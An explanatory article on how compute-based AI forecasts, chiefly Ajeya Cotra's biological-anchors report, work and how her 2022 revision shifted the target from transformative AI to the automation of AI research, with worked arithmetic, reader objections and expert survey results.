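# How compute-based AI forecasts changed their target from transformative AI to automated AI research

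## How training compute was used to forecast transformative AI

Compute-based forecasting estimates when a given kind of AI will arrive. A forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, projects how much developers will be able to buy each year, and finds the first year in which they can buy enough. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors, which she wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It put the median date for "transformative AI" at about 2050. From 2022, she and several other forecasters argued that forecasts should focus on an earlier date, when AI can do most of the work of AI research.

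These forecasts measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and training adjusts them by running the network on many examples. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

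Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so forecasters also use effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. If algorithms in 2030 need a tenth of the operations that 2020 algorithms needed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2030 counts as 10²⁷ FLOP on the 2020 scale.

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. In Filan's (2021) interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, the report's author defined this more exactly as economic growth becoming ten times faster, so that the economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25. The definition deliberately doesn't specify how the AI works, which makes it hard to use in calculations. The report therefore uses a narrower concept, the "transformative model". *Grokking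 Bioanchors*, a guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, defines this as a single trained model that would have such an effect once many copies of it were running. The report uses the year in which someone could afford to train one as a proxy for the year TAI arrives. TAI might arrive sooner if several specialised models could have the same effect, or later if data or suitable training environments were in short supply.

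### From the brain to a training requirement

In the 1990s, Ray Kurzweil and others had already forecast human-level AI by comparing computers with brains. They expected it around when a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, which gave dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought these dates were too early because someone with such a computer would still have to find the program to run on it. Training is the search for that program, and it can take vastly more computation than running the program.

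Her calculation still begins with the brain, which Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had estimated performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The argument is that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of one to ten operations. The estimate is uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude, and some people object that neurons may do much more computation than this. As she explained to Filan, she then lowered the figure by perhaps one order of magnitude because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, and raised it by a couple because human designs tend to be that much less efficient than natural ones. The result is a model that runs on about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. For a language model, that is three or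 four words.

For the anchors based on neural networks, the cost of training follows from one formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, and N is the number of training examples. Cotra estimated N as K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters in the model and K and α are constants fitted to earlier machine learning results. With her central value of 0.8 for α, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples. She estimated P at around 3 × 10¹⁴ for a transformative model, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain.

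Horizon length is how long a model must run on each training example before it gets feedback on how well it did. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. A model that learns StarCraft only from wins and losses has to play for ten minutes to get one piece of feedback, and a student who checks the answer after an hour on a hard textbook problem has a horizon of an hour. For an animal under natural selection, the training example is a whole life, and the feedback is whether it reproduced.

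The report illustrates the effect of H with a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. Learning a game takes a person hours, so H is set to one hour, or 3,600 seconds. The model is between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. With K at 1,700, the scaling rule gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ training examples. Multiplying that by H and by the FLOP per subjective second gives roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 2020 prices of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the training run would cost $200 million, so Cotra was not surprised that nobody had done it. If feedback came every second instead of every hour, the same run would cost about $60,000.

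### The anchors and their weights

Nobody knew the right horizon length for a transformative model. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She therefore split the neural-network estimate into three anchors, and she added three more based on other biological quantities. Each of the six gives a range of values for the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms. She weighted each anchor by the probability that the true requirement falls roughly where it predicts.

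| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Neural network, feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Neural network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
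| Long horizon | Neural network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised that by about three orders of magnitude, mainly because machine-learning systems need much more experience than people do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, played for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while a professional player trains for a few. AlphaStar's training run took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if a run of that size, or one a few orders of magnitude larger, were enough for TAI, some company would probably have done it already. She therefore ruled out all values below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to those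 between 10²³ and 10²⁷, which raised the anchor's median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

The highest estimate, the evolution anchor, multiplies about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²⁵ FLOP per second. This rate assumes that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one was something like a nematode worm. Engineers are unlikely to need to repeat all of that computation, because evolution was not designed to be computationally efficient. The anchor serves mostly as an upper bound, and Cotra gave a 90% probability that this much computation or less would be enough.

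The weights are a matter of judgement, and most of the criticism she received was about them. She told Filan that giving every anchor the same weight barely changed the chance of TAI within 30 years, but changed the chance within five or ten years a good deal. The median therefore depends less on the weights than the early tail of the forecast does, and Open Philanthropy cared most about the early tail.

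### From a requirement to a date

Three trends then determine how fast supply approaches the requirement. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists the values in the report:

- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion by 2025 and doubles every two years until 2040. After that it slows towards a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which itself grows at 3% a year.
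- The price of computation halves every two and a half years.
- Algorithmic progress halves the FLOP requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

All three projections level off. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, the model caps the gain in FLOP per dollar at about six orders of magnitude by 2100 and the gain from algorithms at between one and five. These projections received far less care than the anchors. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, the report describes the price forecasts as those "most likely to be knowably mistaken", and its author had spent the least time on algorithms.

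For each year, the forecasting model compares the affordable FLOP with a probability distribution over the FLOP needed to train a transformative model. The share of the distribution below the affordable amount is the probability that a transformative model could be trained that year.

A rough version of the calculation divides the gap in OOMs by the OOMs gained per year. If the requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP, a round number between the medium-horizon and long-horizon medians, the gap from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP is about 12.5 OOMs. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, gives the expected growth in effective compute as 3.6-fold a year, which turned out to be too low. At that rate, or 0.56 OOMs a year, closing the gap takes about 22 years, which puts transformative AI at around 2042.

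The report's own date is later because growth does not stay at 3.6-fold a year. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every two and a half years, as the report assumes, the jump to a $1 billion training run adds nearly four orders of magnitude by 2025. From then until 2040, the three trends combined give growth of about 2.5-fold a year, which adds another six. Once spending can grow no faster than GDP, growth slows to about 1.8-fold a year. The last three orders of magnitude then take more than a decade, which puts the date in the early 2050s. A constant 3.6-fold a year is close to the average for the first ten years but much too fast for the 2040s.

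The full model gave about an 8% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030, 15% by 2036, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in 2036 because Holden Karnofsky had written in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of TAI within two decades. The model's median was 2052, and with other plausible inputs it was as early as 2040 or as late as 2080. The median forecast for TAI itself was "about 2050", on the view that the reasons to expect TAI earlier or later than the model implied roughly cancelled out.

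The model's median date depends heavily on its supply-side assumptions, as an exercise described by Hadshar shows. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records predicted chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Replacing the original values with theirs, while leaving the FLOP requirement unchanged, moved the median from about 2050 to about 2090. The biggest single cause was spending, which they expected to double only every 8.4 years. This sensitivity is a reason to distrust any single date from the model. It gives little support to the forecasters' later date, since they predicted that the largest training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, and a more expensive one had already taken place by 2023.

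### What the 2020 forecast counted as transformative

The training compute required depends on what the model must be able to do. The report's author told Filan that she had pictured a "virtual human", a system that could do what a remote worker does about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She did not think TAI had to match that exactly, but she expected it to handle almost all the tasks of remote workers, especially scientific research. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, also emphasizes science, describing AI that can automate essentially all the human activities that speed up scientific and technological progress.

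This picture pushed the estimates of horizon length up. Cotra argued that to make growth ten times faster, a model would have to either replace workers across much of the economy or speed up research and development by much more than tenfold, as an "automated scientist/engineer" that does the hardest parts of the work. Either way, it would constantly encounter things that its training had not covered and would have to learn them about as efficiently as a person does. The standard training method is far less efficient than that. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a human in nearly every job that involves language.

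She thought the most likely remedy was meta-learning, which trains a model on the task of learning itself, so that each example is a complete episode in which the model masters something new. Such episodes are long. Evolution seems to have produced efficient learners by selecting over whole generations, which suggests a horizon of months or years. But she saw several ways to shorten it. Human overseers can reward steps that look promising without waiting for the final outcome, a long piece of reasoning can be split into short ones, and skills from short tasks may carry over to longer ones. For these reasons, she gave the most weight to the medium horizon rather than the long one.

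Cotra expected less from models with short horizons. She thought they could automate, or make much more efficient, upwards of 5% of the economically valuable work that people do. Her examples were jobs made up of brief, repetitive tasks with quick feedback, such as customer service, scheduling, copy-editing and routine programming. Code-completion tools already existed in July 2020, and she considered them "a little bit useful". She expected further training to improve them, using signals as simple as whether a program runs and passes its tests.

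## The argument that automating AI research is enough

In August 2022, about two years after finishing the report, Cotra published a revised forecast. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was that she had lowered the bar for a transformative model. She now thought a model could be transformative without being a "virtual human" if it automated most of the tasks in machine-learning research and engineering and this made AI progress many times faster.

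### Two routes to the same place

The difference is easiest to see in the two causal chains that she set side by side:

- **2020:** AI automates science → the world has far more scientists → technological progress enters an explosive feedback loop.
- **2022:** AI automates AI research and development (AI R&D) → AI progress enters an explosive feedback loop → much better AI automates science, among other things → technological progress enters an explosive feedback loop.

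The chain of events in the 2022 forecast ends where the 2020 one does, but a much narrower system can start it. An AI that automates AI research doesn't need to know how to run a drug trial or design an aircraft. It only needs to be good at AI research, which then produces AI that can do the rest. Cotra called this a lower bar mainly because automating one field should be easier than automating all of them. She also expected it to take a smaller model and shorter training horizons.

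Cotra's threshold combines a share of the work ("most") with an effect on speed ("manyfold"). METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecast from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, relates the two with a simple rule. If AI does a share f of the work, human researchers can concentrate on the rest, and their effective labour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating 60% of the work multiplies labour by 2.5, automating 90% by 10, and automating 99% by 100. Progress speeds up by less than this, since experiments need computing power as well as labour. The speed condition is therefore harder to meet, and an AI could do most of the work and still fall short of it. METR avoids this ambiguity by forecasting 99% automation.

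### How much time faster research saves

Cotra explained the effect on timing with an example she called oversimplified. Suppose that, on some date, the field is ten years of human work away from knowing how to train an AI scientist. If AI systems that can do AI development arrive on that date and make progress ten times faster, the same work takes one year.

In general, if R years of work remain and progress becomes s times as fast, the work takes R/s years. The saving is:

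Years saved = R × (1 − 1/s)

The table applies this to ten years of remaining work, with the speed-up starting in 2040. The dates are only for illustration.

| Speed-up (s) | Time the remaining work takes | Years saved | AI scientists arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 10 years | 0 | 2050 |
| 1.3 | 7.7 years | 2.3 | 2047 |
| 2 | 5 years | 5 | 2045 |
| 10 | 1 year | 9 | 2041 |

With a speed-up of 1.3, AI scientists arrive almost eight years after AI starts to accelerate research, so the date when acceleration starts is a poor substitute for the date when AI scientists arrive. A tenfold speed-up shortens the gap to a year, and for most purposes it hardly matters which event a forecaster dates. The claim that automating AI research is enough therefore needs a large speed-up s. Above ten, the exact value makes little difference, because even a hundredfold speed-up would save less than one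 further year.

Near-term forecasts have been closer to the middle rows. Redwood Research, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, expected AI to make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast by early 2027. Engineering is only part of research, and if it takes up half of the total time, doubling its speed makes the whole about 1.3 times as fast. That would be very valuable to a company, but it is far short of what Cotra had in mind.

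The formula also applies the same speed-up to all R years, which is correct only if AI can do all the remaining work. If three of the ten years are spent on work that faster AI research cannot speed up, such as building data centres or collecting laboratory data to train an AI scientist, a tenfold speed-up leaves 3.7 years instead of one. No speed-up can reduce the total below three years.

Later milestones depend more on work other than research. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra discusses "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing in number without human labour. Building this infrastructure takes physical work as well as research. Regulation could also add delays. One reader of the 2022 revision argued that governments might restrict AI as tightly as nuclear power or human cloning, and gave 20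 years as an example of the possible delay.

The 2020 forecast already had a gap like this, between the year someone could afford to train the model and the year the world would change. The 2022 argument adds another gap before that one, and a forecaster who relies on that argument has to believe that both are short.

### A new target, or an earlier date for the old one

A published date can move because the forecaster has changed their view of how fast AI will improve or because they have started forecasting an earlier event, and the two are easy to confuse. Someone who used to forecast AI scientists for 2050 and now forecasts automated AI research for 2040 has moved the date by ten years, but may not have changed their view of how fast AI will improve. The date would move by just as much even if automating AI research did not speed anything up.

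Alternatively, AI scientists may arrive sooner because AI has accelerated the research that leads to them. In the table, a tenfold speed-up brings them forward from 2050 to 2041. This is a change of belief about the world, and its size depends on s. The argument doesn't support adding the ten years to the nine to get 2031, because the forecast is now 2040 for one event and 2041 for the other.

Cotra made both changes in 2022 and listed them separately. Besides lowering the bar for transformative AI, she reconsidered the report's trend lines for algorithms, chip prices and spending. She now thought a model should derive progress from the amount invested in research. AI systems that weren't yet transformative might automate parts of that research, raising total effort above what a growing human workforce could supply. If so, every later milestone would come sooner, including the automation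 of AI research itself, because AI would start helping before it could do most of the research.

The second effect can also push a forecast later. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. A significant part of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated. Both models forecast the full automation of coding, so a change of target can't explain the later date.

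The change of target is easy to miss because Cotra kept both the term "transformative AI" and its definition. She changed only her view of which model would be sufficient to meet that definition. Her 2020 and 2022 dates are therefore forecasts for two quite different systems under the same name.

For some purposes, the earlier event, automated AI research, is the better one to forecast. Cotra wrote that the biggest strategic change she was considering concerned alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. She thought comparatively limited AI might make very fast progress on it in the few months or year before other systems became capable of taking over the world. Anyone who hopes to use that period needs to know when it starts, and a forecast of when AI scientists will arrive would only roughly indicate when it ends.

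### Where the idea came from

The idea that machines might take over the work of improving machines is about as old as computing. Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), includes a 1951 passage in which Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. In 1959, the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, described what he later called an "intelligence explosion", and in 1965 he gave the best-known version of the argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

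Good's conclusion requires the machine to be good at designing machines, but not at the other activities his definition covers, such as poetry or law. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called Good's condition sufficient "but far more than necessary". He pointed out that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, over perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human engineers try far fewer designs but choose them far more cleverly. An AI somewhere in between might make less intelligent improvements than a computer scientist but many more of them, and it could use each one in its search for the next.

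He also set out the case against this. Mice would presumably do no better than chance at modifying mice. Similarly, perhaps no affordable amount of computation lets an AI build better AI until it can do computer science about as well as people can. Human researchers would then have to make all the progress up to that point. This is less of a problem for Cotra's version of the argument because her AI doesn't work alone. Human researchers supply whatever it lacks, and her argument depends on how much faster the field moves as a result.

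Yudkowsky thought the main uncertainty was the return on reinvestment, meaning how much better an AI gets at improving AI by working on itself. He illustrated this with a nuclear pile, in which k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below one, grows steadily if k is slightly above one, and explodes if k is well above one. For AI, a low k would mean the easy discoveries run out faster than the AI gets better at making discoveries.

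Cotra's tenfold example holds for any value of k, because it requires only that AI developers make progress ten times faster, not that they keep getting better at their job. Her claim of an "explosive feedback loop" is stronger and does depend on the returns to research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this stronger claim by weighing two opposing effects. Better AI does better research, but each further software improvement is harder to find than the last. The paper estimates which effect is stronger from data on recent software progress and on how fast research effort has had to grow to sustain it. Someone who expects diminishing returns to prevail can still accept that automating AI research would compress ten years of progress into one.

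The argument's more immediate origins were discussions with Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and others, which Cotra credited with changing her mind about the bar. Christiano is an AI safety researcher, and Shulman had been thinking about the subject for well over a decade. In late 2008, Shulman wrote guest posts during an online debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Hanson about whether AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. Cotra also credited Shulman with suggesting that she model research progress as a result of investment.

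Cotra's older picture resembled what Holden Karnofsky called PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", in his 2021 series on the blog Cold Takes. PASTA would automate AI research along with other research, so it would also speed up its own development. Cotra took from Shulman and Christiano the idea that automating AI research might be enough to bring about the automation of the rest.

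### Objections from Cotra's readers

Several readers who commented on the revision doubted the step from automated research to explosive progress. One argued that computing power limits AI research more than labour does. Another asked what automated research would discover. Cotra had pointed out that machine learning offers a clear-cut space of things to try, such as small changes to a network's architecture or training algorithm. This second reader agreed that brute-force search through such changes would probably bring substantial progress, but suspected that it would find only the easiest improvements, and asked for evidence that efficiency would improve by an order of magnitude or more. The reader thought that a far more efficient learning algorithm might be enough to automate science, but that the search for one seemed much less clear-cut and more like research in any other science.

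For example, Fortune (2026) reported that the independent researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI coding agent search for two days for ways to train a small language model faster. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. When he applied the same changes to a larger but still fairly small model, training became 11% faster.

This experiment gives some support to both sides. The agent found real improvements with very little human effort, and they carried over to a model it had not been working on. But the improvements were small, as the objection predicts. Making training ten times as efficient would take about 20 compounding gains of that size, and later rounds would presumably yield less than the first. The experiment also leaves open whether changes found on small models help with the largest ones, where most of the money goes.

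Cotra's argument doesn't require small changes to add up to an AI scientist. She still expected AI eventually to learn new skills far more efficiently than existing systems do, perhaps because someone would write a much better learning algorithm. But she thought this would probably come after fairly unoriginal coding models had already accelerated AI research enormously. People could keep supplying the difficult ideas while AI did the programming and ran the experiments. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how the ten years in her example would be spent. If most of that time would go on implementing and testing ideas, these models could save most of it. But if progress depends mainly on a few insights that only people can have, the tenfold speed-up would apply to a small part of the work, and AI scientists would arrive not much sooner.

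Another reader saw a tension in the revision. Cotra had written that she did not expect someone to stumble upon a "deep core of intelligence" that would suddenly make AI more general or deeper in its thinking. But the ability to automate AI development seemed to this reader a central example of such a core, because it makes many other abilities far easier to attain.

Cotra disagreed. The coding models of 2022 could automate some parts of a researcher's work a little, and she expected their successors to automate more parts, and more complex ones. This might happen quickly, but she did not expect a long period of little progress followed by a sudden jump.

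Her reply seems right as far as it goes. An ability can lead to many others and still develop gradually, and progress since then looks more like her description than like a sudden jump. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI systems can often complete very large software engineering (SWE) projects if the results are easy and cheap to check, because they can keep trying until they succeed. On many other tasks, they are still limited by poor judgement and often don't notice their own mistakes. Karpathy's problem was easy and cheap to check, since a computer can measure how long a training run takes.

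However, gradual automation complicates the worked example, in which AI developers appear on a single date and progress jumps to ten times its former speed. If AI takes over the work piece by piece, s climbs slowly from one. By the time AI has automated most of the research, some of the ten years' work has already been done at 1.3 or two times the old speed. The date when AI reaches that point also depends on the threshold the forecaster chooses.

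## Why automating AI research was expected to need less training compute

Cotra's lower threshold, automating AI research, brings the date forward only if reaching it takes less training compute. She thought it would because a model that automates one field can be smaller than one that automates every field, AI development suits training with quick feedback, and the first systems that matter don't need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. In her formula, Training FLOP = F × H × N, a smaller model lowers both F, the computation it performs per subjective second, and N, the number of training examples. Quick feedback and the lower requirement for learning efficiency both reduce H, the horizon length.

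### A smaller model

Cotra expected the model to be "appreciably" smaller but gave no figure. Under her formula, a model with a tenth of the parameters needs about a sixth as many training examples. It also performs about a tenth of the FLOP per subjective second, since she assumed that this rises with parameter count. Training it therefore takes about 63 times less compute, a reduction of 1.8 OOMs. Halving the model's size reduces training compute by about half an OOM.

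How much smaller the model could be depends on how much of a brain's ability AI research uses, and the reduction may be only modest. The 2020 estimate already included a reduction of perhaps one order of magnitude because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, so some of this discount predates the change in threshold. AI research also requires a broad set of skills, including programming, mathematics, statistics, reading and writing papers, and deciding which experiments to run with scarce computing power. A model that could do all of this might not be much smaller than one that could do other sciences.

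Cotra still thought automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, and Tom Davidson made a similar assumption in his 2023 model of AI progress. But most of the possible reduction in training compute comes from a shorter horizon length.

### Learning from code

Training with a short horizon takes a very large number of examples with quick feedback on each, and software provides both. Cotra noted in 2020 that the code-completion service TabNine had learned from about two million files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that Microsoft had trained a similar system on 1.2 billion lines of code. In 2022 she listed further sources: companies' private code, recordings of what software engineers type as they work, and purpose-built exercises, some of which could be generated by slightly smaller coding models.

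She also thought that code was unusually good material to learn from, because most of the reasoning behind a program is in some sense present in the program. A biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation that led to it, so a model can learn less from reading it. A programmer can also find out within seconds whether a program runs, while a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow.

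An example from the 2020 report suggests that a model can succeed without mastering the slower parts of a task. A match of the video game Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI trained its Dota system with a horizon of only about two minutes. The system's strategy was mediocre, but it was good enough at fast combat to beat human players. Similarly, a model that programs quickly and accurately might speed up AI research even if it has little sense of which projects are worth doing, especially if people choose the projects. The analogy is limited because a bad research idea is of little use even when it is implemented perfectly.

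### Learning new skills slowly

In 2020, Cotra's median estimate of the horizon was as high as several subjective hours because meta-learning involves long episodes of learning something new. Two years later, she had seen little evidence that training by meta-learning needed less compute than she had thought.

Cotra considered two apparent counterexamples. The first was that language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, such as English sentences followed by their French translations. But someone who knows both languages would see the pattern at once, so the episode lasts only as long as it takes to read the text. The second was EfficientZero, a system that learned video games from a couple of hours of play each. Cotra replied that it used those hours to learn facts such as "the paddle moves left to right", which a person grasps in under a minute, and then searched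 for good moves.

She also said she would change her mind if, for example, a model trained on some video games could learn to play an unfamiliar one decently within a few hours, or if a model handled language well after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

So Cotra still thought training a model to learn efficiently would take a lot of compute, but no longer thought the first transformative models would need this ability. If their main effect is to speed up AI development, they can work on problems close to those in their training data, and only later systems would need to learn efficiently. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* uses the same order of events to answer the worry that automating every job would take decades of data collection. AI would first become superhuman at AI research inside a data centre and then devise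 a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does.

The case for doing without efficient learning is stronger for the start of an acceleration in AI research than for its later stages. Cotra wrote in her own 2020 report that an automated scientist would have to learn a complex field with very little human help, because human researchers could not keep up with the pace. The same applies to AI research once it becomes many times faster. At ten times the old speed, the field would go through a year's worth of change in about five weeks, and a model trained on last year's methods would soon be working on unfamiliar problems. Frequent retraining might solve this, but it uses compute and needs examples of the new methods.

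### The GPT-N anchor

Once short horizons seemed more likely, Cotra added an anchor for the shortest one, called "GPT-N" after a future successor to GPT-3. Under this anchor, training a transformative model takes about as much compute as training a language model of roughly brain size, with feedback after about one subjective second. The old short-horizon anchor covered horizons from one second to about 1,000 seconds, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with an average of about 32 seconds on that scale.

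Training FLOP is proportional to the horizon length. If the model size and the number of examples stay fixed, the saving in OOMs is just the number of factors of ten between the old horizon and the new one:

| Old horizon | In seconds | OOMs saved at a horizon of one second |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the short-horizon anchor | 32 | 1.5 |
| About three hours | 10⁴ | 4 |
| Middle of the medium-horizon anchor (8.8 hours) | 3 × 10⁴ | 4.5 |
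| Middle of the long-horizon anchor (one year) | 3 × 10⁷ | 7.5 |

The three anchor horizons are Cotra's. Three hours is an illustrative round figure for her "multiple subjective hours", and the savings come from simple arithmetic, not from her published estimates. By the same arithmetic, subtracting 1.5 orders of magnitude from her short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP gives a rough size of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the GPT-N anchor. That is about six orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's training compute, while her medium-horizon median is 11 orders of magnitude more.

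Moving entirely from a three-hour horizon to a one-second horizon would reduce the estimated training compute by the full four orders of magnitude. Cotra moved only partway, giving GPT-N significant weight but keeping longer horizons in the forecast. The anchor also assumes a model about the size of a brain, so any reduction from using a smaller model would be additional.

The calculation assumes that almost all the training has quick feedback. Cotra thought developers would probably supplement training on text prediction with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing well on tasks. But she expected this stage to need many orders of magnitude fewer examples.

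That assumption matters because a few long examples can dominate the average horizon. If one example in 100 takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, the average rises to about 10⁴ seconds and the whole saving of four OOMs disappears. For training to need at most twice the compute of training on one-second examples alone, no more than one example in a million could be that long.

In 2020, Cotra tried a gentler version, in which longer skills build partly on shorter ones. A fixed share of the training examples goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of what remains goes to a timescale ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes with a share of 80% and 4.4 years with a share of 20%. She was very uncertain which version was right, and thought that different intuitions about this explained much of the disagreement over dates among the people she had talked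 to. The lower threshold gave her a reason to expect a short horizon for AI development in particular, but she had no measurement of that horizon.

### What the Chinchilla result changed

Another 2022 revision concerned N, the number of training examples. Cotra had based her exponent of 0.8 largely on language-model experiments from 2020. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published new experiments, known as Chinchilla after their model. They found that getting the best performance from a fixed amount of compute requires increasing the number of examples in direct proportion to the number of parameters, which makes the exponent 1.

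Cotra took this as a reason to expect a higher requirement. She had fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain and then estimated how much data a model of that size needs. Her transformative model has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, 3.2 OOMs more than GPT-3's roughly 1.75 × 10¹¹. Between those two sizes, the number of training examples grows by 3.2 OOMs with the new exponent, up from 2.6 with the old one, which adds about 0.6 OOMs to the training compute. The full increase is larger because the new rule also requires more data at GPT-3's size.

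One of her readers thought this was backwards. Developers could still train models in the old proportions, so a better recipe could only reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Another reader questioned the comparison with the brain. An animal can get twice as much experience only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, and both have large drawbacks. Brains may therefore have evolved to be larger and learn from less data than the models a developer with plenty of data would choose to train. In that case, a much smaller network could match a brain by training on more examples.

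Chinchilla raises the estimate of training compute if a network must have as many parameters as a brain has synapses and also be well trained, but lowers it if the network only has to reach a certain level of performance. Developers care about performance, so the second assumption, which the readers make, seems closer to the real problem. But it gives forecasters no good way to get from the brain to a number of FLOP, since no one knows what level of performance on predicting text would be enough.

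Chinchilla matters less for the change of threshold. Changing N changes the compute requirement by the same factor at every horizon, so a three-hour horizon still requires four OOMs more than a one-second horizon. Using a smaller model helps slightly more than before, since a tenfold reduction in size now cuts the requirement by two OOMs instead of 1.8. The greater need for data is a more serious problem for GPT-N. One reader put the public text available for training at about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and the report's median requirement at 22 trillion examples, even under the old rule. Private code, computer-generated exercises, audio and video could fill part of that gap.

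### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers might be expected to know whether their work is easier to automate than other skilled work. In repeated large surveys by AI Impacts, a research group, most said their own field would be among the harder ones to automate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reported the first survey, from 2016. Respondents expected AI to outperform people at driving trucks by 2027, at retail work by 2031 and at surgery by 2053, and expected the job of AI researcher to take longer than any of these.

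*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents. Some named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines would take over completely. The largest group of answers, 91, was in "Computer and Mathematical" occupations, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56.

Respondents also estimated when AI could do particular tasks. They gave AI a 50% chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, or by about 2042. That was two years after their date for wiring a new house and only five years before their date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. If they were right, AI that can do AI research would take almost as long to arrive as AI that can do everything. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the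 group repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote the page.

The surveys conflict with Cotra's view less than the ranking suggests. In the surveys, a job is fully automatable only when unaided machines can do all of it better and more cheaply than people, whereas Cotra's threshold requires AI to do only most of the tasks, with people doing the rest. The 2023 respondents expected AI to do parts of the work much sooner. They gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could download a language model and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular use) without help. They expected it to be 12 years before AI could replicate a good machine-learning paper and 19 before it could write one. Cotra would also predict that AI automates engineering before original research.

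The answers also depend heavily on how the question is put. Respondents gave a date of 2047 for machines that could do every task but 2116 for machines that could do every job, although the two are nearly the same event. Respondents who gave a year for each of several probabilities put machines that could do every task 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of several years put them 34 years away. Compared with these differences, a two-year gap between the dates for wiring a house and writing a paper means very little. Grace and colleagues also note that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack skill at forecasting.

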